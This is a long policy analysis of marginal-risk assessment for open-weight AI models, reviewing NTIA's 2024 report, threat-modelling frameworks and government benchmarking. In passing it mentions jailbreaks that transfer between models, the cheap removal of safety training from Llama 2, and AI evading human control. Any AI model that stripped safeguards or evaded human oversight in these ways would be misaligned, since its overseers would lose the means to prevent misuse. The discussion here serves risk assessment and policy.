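Some reviewers adapted threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what defences already exist. They hoped to explain why researchers kept disagreeing about the same models. For example, open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the public internet. A study that reports only what the models can do therefore doesn't show that they added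 any danger.

Their framework has six steps, which they worked through for two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter photos of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
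| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of success with an open model | Non-experts can target specific people, with documented harm |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | The models run on phones and laptops, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
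| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

In step 4, reviewers can also compare the open release with a hypothetical alternative, such as the developer offering the same model only through an API. A reviewer who chooses that baseline has to check how well the API's safeguards work rather than assume that a closed release is safe.

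Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show by itself that open weights had made society less safe, though the studies were not necessarily wrong.

The cybersecurity verdict in the table is now out of date. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Closed models such as Mythos Preview can now find and exploit software flaws, and open-weight models are only months behind. The marginal risk may still be modest because defenders can use these models too, but a reviewer could not rely on the 2024 analysis to show that.

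### NTIA's three conditions

Kapoor and colleagues left the choice of baseline to the reviewer. NTIA fixed three baselines and counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met a condition for each:

1. Its size differs between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and such models without them.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for non-AI technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
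3. It comes from models whose weights will become widely available in the future, over and above those whose weights are already public.

NTIA considered the comparison with public weights most relevant to policies that would restrict releases.

A risk must meet every condition to count as marginal, so the most demanding baseline decides the result. A model might help a fraudster far more than a search engine does, but the risk is not marginal if a closed model gives the same help. The harm may still be serious, and NTIA's test shows only that a rule about open weights is the wrong remedy. The test is therefore safe to use only if somebody else is dealing with the risks of AI in general.

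The comparison with smaller models is the least convincing of the three. As small models catch up with older, larger ones, a harm can stop counting as marginal even as it becomes easier to cause. NTIA avoided this result for biological design tools only by setting aside the size limit.

It also gave no figure for how large a difference had to be. It said officials should consider whether future models would present "substantially greater" marginal risks or benefits than existing ones.

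### One release, four baselines

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes persuasive phishing emails. If the developer publishes the weights, criminals will carry out 1,470 successful phishing attacks a year (an invented figure) on small businesses in one country.

| Baseline | Attacks a year (invented) | Difference from 1,470 |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1,000 | 470 |
| Only AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters | 1,100 | 370 |
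| All of today's models, but not the new one | 1,400 | 70 |
| All of today's models, with the new one available only as a hosted service | 1,420 | 50 |

The release meets all of NTIA's conditions. Publishing the weights leads to 50 more attacks than hosting the model would, because the developer cannot ban criminals, who can also remove the safeguards. Large models as a group lead to more attacks than older technology or small models do. The new weights also lead to 70 more attacks than would occur with only the models already available.

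The result depends on how safe the closed alternative is. If the hosted service's safeguards were so weak that it also led to 1,470 attacks, the marginal risk of publishing the weights would be zero, even though small businesses would suffer just as many attacks.

The added risk of releasing weights also depends on what other developers do. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model in six months, keeping the weights private prevents about 25 attacks in the first year and none after that.

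A supporter of the release could truthfully say that it adds 50 attacks, and an opponent that AI has added 470. The figure of 50 is the right one for deciding whether to publish the weights or host the model. Spending on fraud prevention also has to account for the other attacks, because 400 of the 470 would happen without the new model.

Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The 70 extra attacks in the example are a 5% increase on 1,400, whereas a 5% increase on 20 would be one extra attack.

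### How small increases add up

A reviewer who compares each release only with the last one may accept a 5% increase in risk every time. If every release adds 5%, the risk after *n* releases is 1.05ⁿ times what it was at the start, so it doubles in about 14 releases. In the phishing example, the number of attacks would rise from 1,400 to about 2,770 without any reviewer seeing an increase of more than 5%.

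Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk, or they could end up in a "boiling frog" scenario, in which nobody notices the danger because it grows slowly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, calling this a "slippery slope".

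Real risks may not compound this way, because criminals often replace an old model with a new one and defences improve between releases. But releases are frequent. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from the 16 months to April 2026. If only a third of them had each increased the risk by 5%, it would have been on course to double in about a year and a half.

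Developers of closed models also compare themselves with each other. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks made such comparisons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to relax their safeguards if a rival had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues objected that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, and that two models can be more harmful together than either is alone. They also doubted that an aviation regulator would let an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

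Reviewers can compare a new system with existing technology without eroding safety standards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because GAMAB allows no increase in risk, the baseline can only get safer. AI reviews that tolerate a small increase each time let the baseline become more dangerous.

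Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking by AI developers. One commenter thought the concept could not hide much risk, because there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A reply gave the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The overall probability is 99.2% with all three and 96% with two, so each developer adds only about three percentage points. Each could call its marginal risk small, even though an 80% chance of disaster from any one of them alone would be intolerable.

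NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of open and closed models should both be managed. This rules out treating a low marginal risk as proof of safety, which is the worst use of the method. But NTIA set no limit on total risk and kept public weights as one of its baselines, so a reviewer who followed its conditions could still approve 14 releases in a row.

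Marginal risk would still matter if governments set a limit on total risk. After those 14 releases, blocking the next one would prevent about 140 attacks and leave the other 2,770, because nobody can recall the earlier weights. A government needs the marginal figure to know what a restriction would achieve, and the total to know whether it should tolerate any further increase.

### Evidence that comes too late

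NTIA's comparison with weights that are already public requires evidence about models that developers have not yet released. Research on existing models can establish the baseline, but it shows little about what the next model will add. As NTIA warned, proof may therefore come only after the model is released.

Even then, the evidence may be unclear. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers struggle to learn how far an open-weight model has spread or what harm it has done. They report that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, but a download count doesn't show how people used the model.

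Developers can produce some of the missing evidence by attacking their own models first. They fine-tune a copy for harmful tasks, as a determined criminal might, and compare it with the open and closed models already available. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models with harmful fine-tuning before release and said the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The result is only an estimate, because outsiders may later have better data, methods or tools.

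Few developers do enough testing of this kind. Paskov and colleagues proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models and found that only one of the 37 model families met all four, while most met none.

There is also little evidence of how well defences against misuse work in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues call a key gap in what is known about open-weight models. Removing harmful material from the training data is one promising defence. It can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but it may also remove useful abilities. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and that these evaluations need to go beyond the tests used for closed models because users can remove the protections.

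NTIA suggested watching leading indicators, which are measurements that give advance warning of a capability or risk in open-weight models. The abilities of the best closed models are an obvious indicator, since open models tend to acquire them later. But NTIA accepted that a model's marginal risk would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of its performance.

When evidence is this scarce, the outcome depends heavily on who has to supply it. A release is more likely to go ahead if the government must prove marginal risk before restricting it, and more likely to be delayed if the developer must prove that the marginal risk is small. The concept of marginal risk does not settle which rule is better, because that depends on how much harm an irreversible mistake could do and how much society would lose by waiting.

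### Applying the same test to benefits

NTIA applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks. If a hospital already runs a good open-weight model on its own computers, a new release gives it only the improvement over that model. The same is true of researchers who already have weights to study. People often overlook this and describe the benefits of open weights as if the alternative were no model at all.

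A reviewer can bias the result by using different baselines for risks and benefits. If the reviewer compares a release's risks with those of today's models but its benefits with a world without AI, almost any release will look worthwhile. Swapping the baselines makes almost any release look reckless.

Kapoor and colleagues said that their framework could not be used to decide whether to release a model, because it could not weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and left out the downsides of keeping a model closed. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. These benefits include adapting models to minority languages and giving poorer regions access to systems they could not afford to train.

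*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a mathematical way to weigh the two sides. Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get a similar capability another way. A well-funded attacker might steal the weights of a closed model or use a comparable foreign one, while a small organisation trying to defend itself might have to wait.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λt). If the model would add an amount *q* to the group's capability, immediate release increases the group's expected capability at that date by

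*q* × e^(−λt).

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. One year on, release adds 0.39*q* for the attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders, so the defenders gain more if the model is equally useful to both groups.

That alone is not an argument for release. Casual criminals have few other routes to the capability, so they gain nearly the whole of *q*. A reviewer must also decide how much harm each group would do with its gain, how much harm the defenders would prevent, and how heavily to weigh the fact that nobody can reverse a release. Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each policy was best under some assumptions, and how often it was best depended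 strongly on the input ranges Commey chose.

The model is more useful for testing arguments than for choosing a policy. For instance, the claim that "attackers will get it anyway" may be true of a foreign intelligence agency but not of the casual criminals who would send most of the extra phishing emails.

### Fixing the baseline and deciding when to test again

One simple improvement is for developers to state which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of companies' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

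The problem remained in 2026. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They say there is still no settled way to compare risks that also detects a build-up across the industry. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparisons with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, and contrasts them with comparisons that use a human or non-AI baseline.

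With a fixed baseline, it becomes harder each year to estimate how much crime there would have been with the technology of 2023. A fixed limit on total risk also penalises latecomers, because early developers can use up most of the permitted increase, and a newcomer's model may then be blocked even if it adds very little risk. Reporting both figures is probably the best compromise. In the phishing example, these would be 50 extra attacks from publishing the weights and 470 since the arrival of modern AI.

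*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for open weights. It uses marginal risk to decide how thoroughly to test a model and absolute limits to decide whether to release it. The proposal comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has a stake in the rules because it releases open-weight models.

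Reviewers first compare the model with existing tools and closed models. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model level with them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests. The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone according to the remaining risk. A green model can be fully released, a yellow one should have a staged or restricted release, and a red one has its release suspended. The limits are stricter than for closed models because the developer must consider the most dangerous version a well-resourced outsider could make.

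Tse and colleagues also say that an assessment stops being valid after any material change to the training data, later training methods, model architecture, use of tools or form of release, and that developers should then repeat the relevant tests. They say developers should also review periodically whether capabilities have built up enough across releases to call for a different threshold.

The weakness of this scheme is that it sets the amount of testing by comparison with the best closed models. As those improve, open-weight models can become more dangerous every year, stay well below them, and still qualify for simplified tests. The red zone is supposed to catch dangerous models, but simplified tests are more likely to miss the danger. It would be safer to base the amount of testing on what the model itself can do.

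Timing also matters because a developer cannot suspend a release once the weights are published. If a later test puts the model in the red zone, the developer can still warn people and help them prepare. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have changed course at any stage before publication.

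## What did the 2024 report find and recommend?

In July 2024, NTIA told the president that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to watch for particular dangers and prepare to act on them. The agency drew on the comments, published research, government assessments and news stories, and ran no tests of its own for the report. The evidence was much stronger on some subjects than on others.

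### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

NTIA thought open weights might help someone build such a weapon because more people could fine-tune a capable model on specialist data, including people who could not trick a closed model into answering. Anyone who did so could also share the altered model with instructions for misusing it.

The agency stated without qualification that no model available in July 2024, open or closed, gave more help with these weapons than the internet already did. Its evidence did not support that confidence. The endnote to that sentence cited no test and mentioned only AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a possible counterexample. NTIA's evidence better supported its statement, elsewhere in the same discussion, that it was unclear how the information from open models compared with what people could get from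 closed models or search engines.

The report's main experimental source was a RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, published in January 2024, in which testers explored how AI might help with a large biological attack. NTIA cautioned that past evaluations might not cover every open model, or closed models whose weights might one day become public. It expected more danger from models trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons data, and from models much better at multi-step reasoning. It was also wary of biological design tools because they can create new information, whereas language models mostly spread what is already available.

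However, information may not be the main obstacle, because someone with a design still needs the materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make the weapon. NTIA did not know whether it would be easier to jailbreak a future closed model or to modify an open one, or how much this would depend on the model's size and the user's expertise. It wanted researchers to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, which was good advice, since its own sources dealt mainly with biology.

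The executive order's three examples of dangers also included the evasion of human control. NTIA discussed this risk only in an endnote, where it called the risk speculative and said that AI agents could not yet carry out complex, open-ended tasks independently.

### Cyberattack and defence

NTIA's evidence on cybersecurity came from technical papers, official threat assessments and some reports of real attacks. Attackers could use open models to write phishing emails, clone voices, produce malware, find software flaws or attack other AI systems. The security company CrowdStrike had reported that criminals were using Meta's Llama 2, apparently to help them steal employees' login details. NTIA wrote in its main text that the model "may have helped" and in an endnote that it "has already helped", so it is unclear how confident the agency was that the model had helped. NTIA also cited an experiment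 in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had judged in January 2024 that finding and exploiting flaws would continue to depend on human expertise in the near term, so any benefit would go mainly to attackers who were already capable. NTIA thought the largest near-term increase in risk from open weights might be in phishing and similar deception. Free attack tools had been spreading for years, and hackers might not bother to rebuild methods that already worked. Later models have made this assessment out of date.

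Open models also help defenders. A company can fine-tune one to detect threats in its own data, and can use a model that finds flaws to repair its own software. NTIA noted, however, that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. It also reported that a jailbreak that worked on Llama 2 worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Research on open weights can therefore expose weaknesses in closed models, which helps either attackers or defenders, depending on who acts on the discovery first.

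The agency reached no conclusion about how much open weights added to cyber risk, but said the added risk probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill.

### Geopolitics

NTIA, citing Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, said that American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. It said developers in "countries of concern" could build on them and spend the savings elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories were using the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well. NTIA warned that military and intelligence services could do the same. This would weaken American controls on chip exports, because a country needs fewer advanced chips if it can download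 a model instead of training one.

The agency also thought that countries might adopt different rules. A government that banned open weights would have to block foreign websites that hosted them, which could split the internet. Other governments might copy the stricter rules, leaving the United States with less influence over international standards.

NTIA argued that wide use of American models would help the United States set global norms and strengthen its ties with places that support open models, such as South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland. It also argued that developing countries with access to American models might use fewer models from US rivals. This was the least well-supported part of the report. The whole discussion of geopolitical benefits has one endnote, which cites two comments about managing risk and harmonising regulation. NTIA also assumed that American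 open models would remain attractive enough for other countries to choose them.

NTIA did not know how much American open-weight models contributed to foreign military research, or whether the countries doing that research would rather use their own models. Anyone proposing export controls on model weights would need to know both.

### Sexual images, deepfakes and discrimination

NTIA's firmest finding of harm concerned sexual images of children and nonconsenting adults. It relied on researchers at Stanford, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery), Kapoor and colleagues, and commenters such as Thorn. NTIA concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk compared with both closed models and older technology. Offenders could cheaply produce realistic images of particular people in quantities that could overwhelm police and online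 platforms.

But these images came from models far smaller than those the president had asked about. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the main examples, has 860 million parameters, and NTIA knew of no open image generator with more than 10 billion. NTIA's best-documented case of marginal risk therefore gave little support to restricting large models, and the agency cited it as a reason not to. The case could have supported rules on image generators of any size, but NTIA instead suggested measures such as better content moderation and support for victims.

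The report found less evidence that open weights had worsened political deepfakes. The best-known American example, a January 2024 phone call that imitated President Biden's voice, came from a closed model. Campaigners in India had used open models to make personalised videos for voters, but according to some accounts after the election, the technology had mainly helped politicians speak to people in more languages. NTIA concluded that open models might not add much to the problem yet, but could as they improved.

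Researchers also disagreed about disinformation. Open models make it cheaper to produce, but some experts thought getting people to see it was the harder task. NTIA wanted more research on how people react to false information they get directly from a chatbot, compared with false information they read on social media.

NTIA could not say whether open weights increased or reduced discrimination overall. Users can remove safeguards against bias from a model that they use in lending or health care, but open weights also let many more people test a model for bias. Companies that use the models face the same civil rights laws whether the weights are open or closed.

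### Competition and research

To assess competition, NTIA used economic research, company figures and many comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost around $100 million to train. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power and data, would have had $2.6 billion over six years.

Releasing weights does little to close that gap, so the agency did not expect open releases to do much to change the market for the most advanced models. Like some commenters, it expected more competition among products built on AI models. A start-up that uses open weights can switch cloud suppliers and does not have to worry that a competitor will cut off its API access.

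Open weights also let universities and nonprofits do research they could not otherwise afford. But NTIA pointed out that many still lack the computing power and data to make full use of a model. Developers of open models usually know less about how people use them, so they have less information for improving the next version. If customers choose free models over paid ones, companies may also have less reason to fund expensive research.

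Services that rely on the same few models could all fail together, as a16z had warned, or all wrongly reject the same people. More open models might reduce these risks, but an open model that became popular enough could create them too. The agency could not say how open weights would affect the concentrated markets for chips and other inputs, or how many of the benefits would last if companies released the weights without the training data.

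### The verdict

NTIA ended its review of the evidence with five unanswered questions:

- How much do open weights lower the barriers to making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons?
- Do they advance safety research more than they create risks of misuse or loss of control?
- Do they help cyberattackers more than defenders?
- Do they enable more discrimination than research on bias can prevent?
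- How should the government weigh all of this against the spread of sexual abuse images?

In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA could not determine whether the marginal benefits of open weights exceeded the marginal risks, either overall or within each area. The accompanying online summary describes "epistemic humility" as the wisest course in some cases, meaning that officials should admit how little they know.

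The agency therefore did not recommend restrictions, but it did not rule them out for the future. It also argued against restricting models as a precaution, because a ban would prevent researchers and officials from gathering the evidence they needed. This argument is convincing for models similar to those already public, but less so for a much more capable model, which researchers could first study under the kind of controlled access that Barrett had proposed.

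In practice the verdict also favoured release. Developers could keep publishing weights while the government studied the question, so the uncertainty cost them nothing.

### The three options

NTIA compared three approaches.

| Option | What it could involve | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Bans on wide release, export controls, licences, compulsory staged release | Makes biological weapons harder to design; slows rival countries and non-state groups | Hinders safety research and transparency; drives talent and investment abroad; misses small models; fails if other countries release similar models |
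| Monitor and prepare | Regular testing, information from companies, expert staff, plans for responding | Gives the government time to learn; allows targeted action; keeps the benefits of openness | Costs the government money; burdens companies, especially small ones; may expose trade secrets; may achieve little if done badly |
| Accept or promote openness | No intervention, or subsidies and favourable purchasing rules | Imposes the least regulation; helps small firms and academics; gives researchers models to examine | Limits the government's ability to understand and reduce risks; may spread dangerous capabilities to states and amateurs |

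The strength of the objection about other countries depends on whether they can match the restricted model soon, and are willing to publish it.

The agency chose to monitor and prepare, but its advice also included parts of the other two approaches. It wanted to keep restrictions available and suggested that the government could subsidise open models. It had warned that such incentives "may well exacerbate" many of the risks, but did not explain how the government should avoid this.

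### Collecting evidence

NTIA organised its recommendations as a cycle in which the government would collect evidence, evaluate it and, if necessary, act.

To collect evidence, officials would encourage and standardise audits of AI models, and require them where appropriate and legal. NTIA particularly wanted audits of closed models that were ahead of the best open ones. It expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. The government would also do its own research, fund outside researchers and help them get access to some closed models.

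NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use foundation models should be tested before developers release the weights, and that testers publish the results as far as possible. It did not say what should happen if a model did badly.

Officials would also keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would record one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the outside world, or social, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can buy the materials for a weapon.

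The leading indicators are the most valuable. For example, if a test shows that a closed model can find serious software flaws, officials know that open models may soon do the same. NTIA also proposed comparing how fast open and closed models improve on difficult tasks, which would help officials predict when an open model will catch up.

### The policymaking runway

To evaluate the evidence, officials would first measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open-weight one.

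Officials may have less time to act than the full runway, because a developer may not reveal a dangerous capability right away. In a hypothetical case, a closed model acquires such a capability in January, the developer reveals it in March, and an open model matches it in September. The runway is eight months, but officials have only six. If testing takes four months, two remain for legal advice, talks with other countries and a decision.

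NTIA had about nine months for its review, which produced only advice. Stability AI had estimated that open models took eight to ten months to catch up with closed ones. If so, a government that took as long as NTIA would often finish too late. If an open-weight developer reached a capability first, the government would have no lead time.

### Ten factors for judging a model

Officials would also need to decide which models to watch. NTIA illustrated the weakness of the executive order's size criterion with two Meta models. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition, but it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 70B on several tests. The agency was willing to use numbers such as training operations as an initial filter, and listed ten factors for a fuller judgement:

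1. The number of parameters.
2. The computing resources needed for training.
3. The training data, including its size, quality and confidentiality, and how hard it would be to reproduce.
4. The model's architecture and training methods.
5. Versatility, or the types of task it can perform.
6. Potential risks, meaning identified uses that cause specific harms.
7. Access and adoption, or how many people, organisations and systems use the model or feel its effects.
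8. Emergence, the ability to do things that its developers did not explicitly train it to do.
9. Evaluated capabilities, including how it interacts with people.
10. The kinds of information it handles, such as text, images or genetic data.

The list could catch a small biological model that a parameter count would miss. But NTIA gave the factors no weights or cutoffs and said their importance would vary with the situation, so two agencies could use the list and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Officials can check the size of a model and its training data before release, but they can measure other factors, such as adoption, only afterwards, which is too late to help.

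Falling costs make it even harder to decide which models a rule should cover. If small models become more dangerous, that is a reason to cover more of them. But if very large numbers of people can train such models, officials may be unable to enforce a broad rule, which is a reason to cover fewer. NTIA recognised both arguments in an endnote and left the choice to policymakers.

### Acting on the results

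NTIA wanted the government to consider intervening once a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* described this as "a relatively high standard". The standard is also difficult to apply, since NTIA said marginal risks and benefits were extremely hard to quantify.

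The strongest response would keep a model from the public, even through an API. A milder one would allow hosted access but keep the weights private, and the government could require platforms to remove restricted weights. NTIA thought that existing export-control law might authorize some restrictions and that others might need an act of Congress, but it did not examine the legal question in detail. It suggested that a restriction would face fewer free-speech challenges if officials based it on, for example, a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control.

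Like Skowron, NTIA expected that the best remedy would often have nothing to do with model weights. Better email filters could stop phishing, and controls on physical materials could stop someone from building a weapon. The government could also make vulnerable systems more resilient, so that attacks would do less damage.

### The monitoring template

NTIA illustrated the process in an appendix with a hypothetical risk. In the example, foundation models let more people make a weapon and do it in smaller teams, which makes an attack by someone inside the United States more likely.

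Evaluators would track two indicators: how much specialist knowledge a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. They would first test the best open and closed models. Experts would then judge how much each model helped, including whether it could suggest materials that were easier to buy.

The template lists three government responses besides doing nothing. The government could restrict certain classes of models, including open weights and access to closed models. It could restrict the materials. Or it could require security controls when customers fine-tune closed models through an API on sensitive data, such as biological or chemical data.

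| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning controls |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
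| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose testers find that a closed model would let someone with a specialised doctorate make the weapon with lightly regulated materials. The template calls for no action. A year later, a better closed model lets someone with a master's degree do the same. The agency in charge would then consider either tightening the rules for buying the materials, without restricting open weights, or acting before an open model caught up to try to stop developers from releasing comparable weights.

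If heavily regulated suppliers are the only source, the government has already restricted the materials, so the remaining response for an average adult is to restrict models. NTIA did not explain why it dropped fine-tuning controls from that row, although they would still make a closed model harder to misuse.

The template shows that a model's danger depends on things outside the model. It also requires officials to decide in advance how they would respond to a given test result. But it omits much of what they would need to know, including how often an attempt would succeed. A model that helps one adult in ten thousand is very different from one that helps half of them. The template also does not separate open models from closed ones, show what people could already do without AI, or include benefits, so it does not apply the marginal-risk test that NTIA used in the rest of the report.

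The template includes restricting models as a possible response in 11 of its 16 cells. That fits poorly with NTIA's statement that such restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk". NTIA said that the template only showed how a decision might work, and that subject experts should develop the real versions. It did not say which cells the models of July 2024 would have fallen into.

### Missing thresholds and missing capacity

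The report is easiest to criticize for asking for thresholds without setting any. In an accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) listed "developing and maintaining" them among the government's future tasks. A threshold is useful because people agree on it before they know which company it will affect. Without one, officials, developers and critics can argue about what each test result means while developers keep publishing weights.

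NTIA had reasons to let others set the thresholds. It had little time and no special expertise in weapons, and a badly chosen threshold could have committed the government to a poor policy, as the report's criticism of parameter counts suggests. But the agency could have proposed provisional thresholds for one or two well-understood risks, or said who should set them and by when.

NTIA admitted that the government "does not currently have the capacity" to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. Its plan for doing so required specialists in computing, law, social science and weapons, secure storage for confidential results, and cooperation between agencies. NTIA said this would probably need significant investment but did not estimate the cost. It also did not name an agency to run the whole programme or set a date for the first assessment.

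These gaps weaken NTIA's case for monitoring rather than restriction, which rested partly on giving the government time to prepare. That time helps only if someone uses it to hire staff and run tests. Without staff and tests, monitoring would be hard to distinguish from the hands-off approach NTIA had rejected. The recommendation's success therefore depended on whether others would fund it and carry it out.

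### Reactions at publication

The administration presented the report as support for openness. NTIA said in its press release that it was "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring. The report itself was less positive, concluding that nobody could yet tell whether the benefits exceeded the risks. Davidson told the Associated Press that the report took "a more balanced view" than the previous year's strong narrative about risk, according to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*.

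The position had potential support in both parties. The presidential election was three months away, and PBS noted that JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had also strongly supported open-source AI. Vance had warned that the heads of large technology companies wanted regulations that could protect them from competitors.

Groups that had supported openness welcomed the result. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark". Garcia said that concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restriction. This matches part of NTIA's conclusion, but NTIA also found the evidence too weak to rule restrictions out. Garcia also welcomed the plan to expand the government's ability to monitor AI and respond flexibly.

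Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute praised the report's focus on marginal risk and its call for rigorous evidence, in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024). The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions launched by IBM and Meta, was encouraged that the report agreed with a recent Federal Trade Commission statement on the benefits of open weights. That September, Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, also used the word "balanced" in the title of a commentary, *NTIA’s Balanced Approach* (2024).

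Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), issued in March before the report was published, mainly called for better methods of predicting when highly capable AI would arrive and for the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA's plan for leading indicators met much of the first request. But the agency left those weights unrestricted until the government had built a monitoring system and found enough evidence to act.

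## What does government testing show that written comments cannot?

Government testing can show how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In 2024, commenters could only estimate this, and their estimates to NTIA ranged from six to 18 months. Government testers have since given both kinds of model the same tasks, and in 2026 they put the gap at four to eight months, depending on the model and the tasks.

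The estimates come from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. NTIA had expected the Safety Institute to test leading models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards.

### How testers turn scores into months

Testers first choose benchmarks, which are sets of tasks they can score in the same way for every model. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The cyber benchmark has 285 exercises in which the model must break into a practice system. In one of the software benchmarks, the model must rewrite programs in a different programming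 language.

CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers it controlled, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark to check that it had set the model up correctly. On longer tasks, it limited how much text each model could process, since a model with a higher limit can make more attempts at a problem.

To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

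*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

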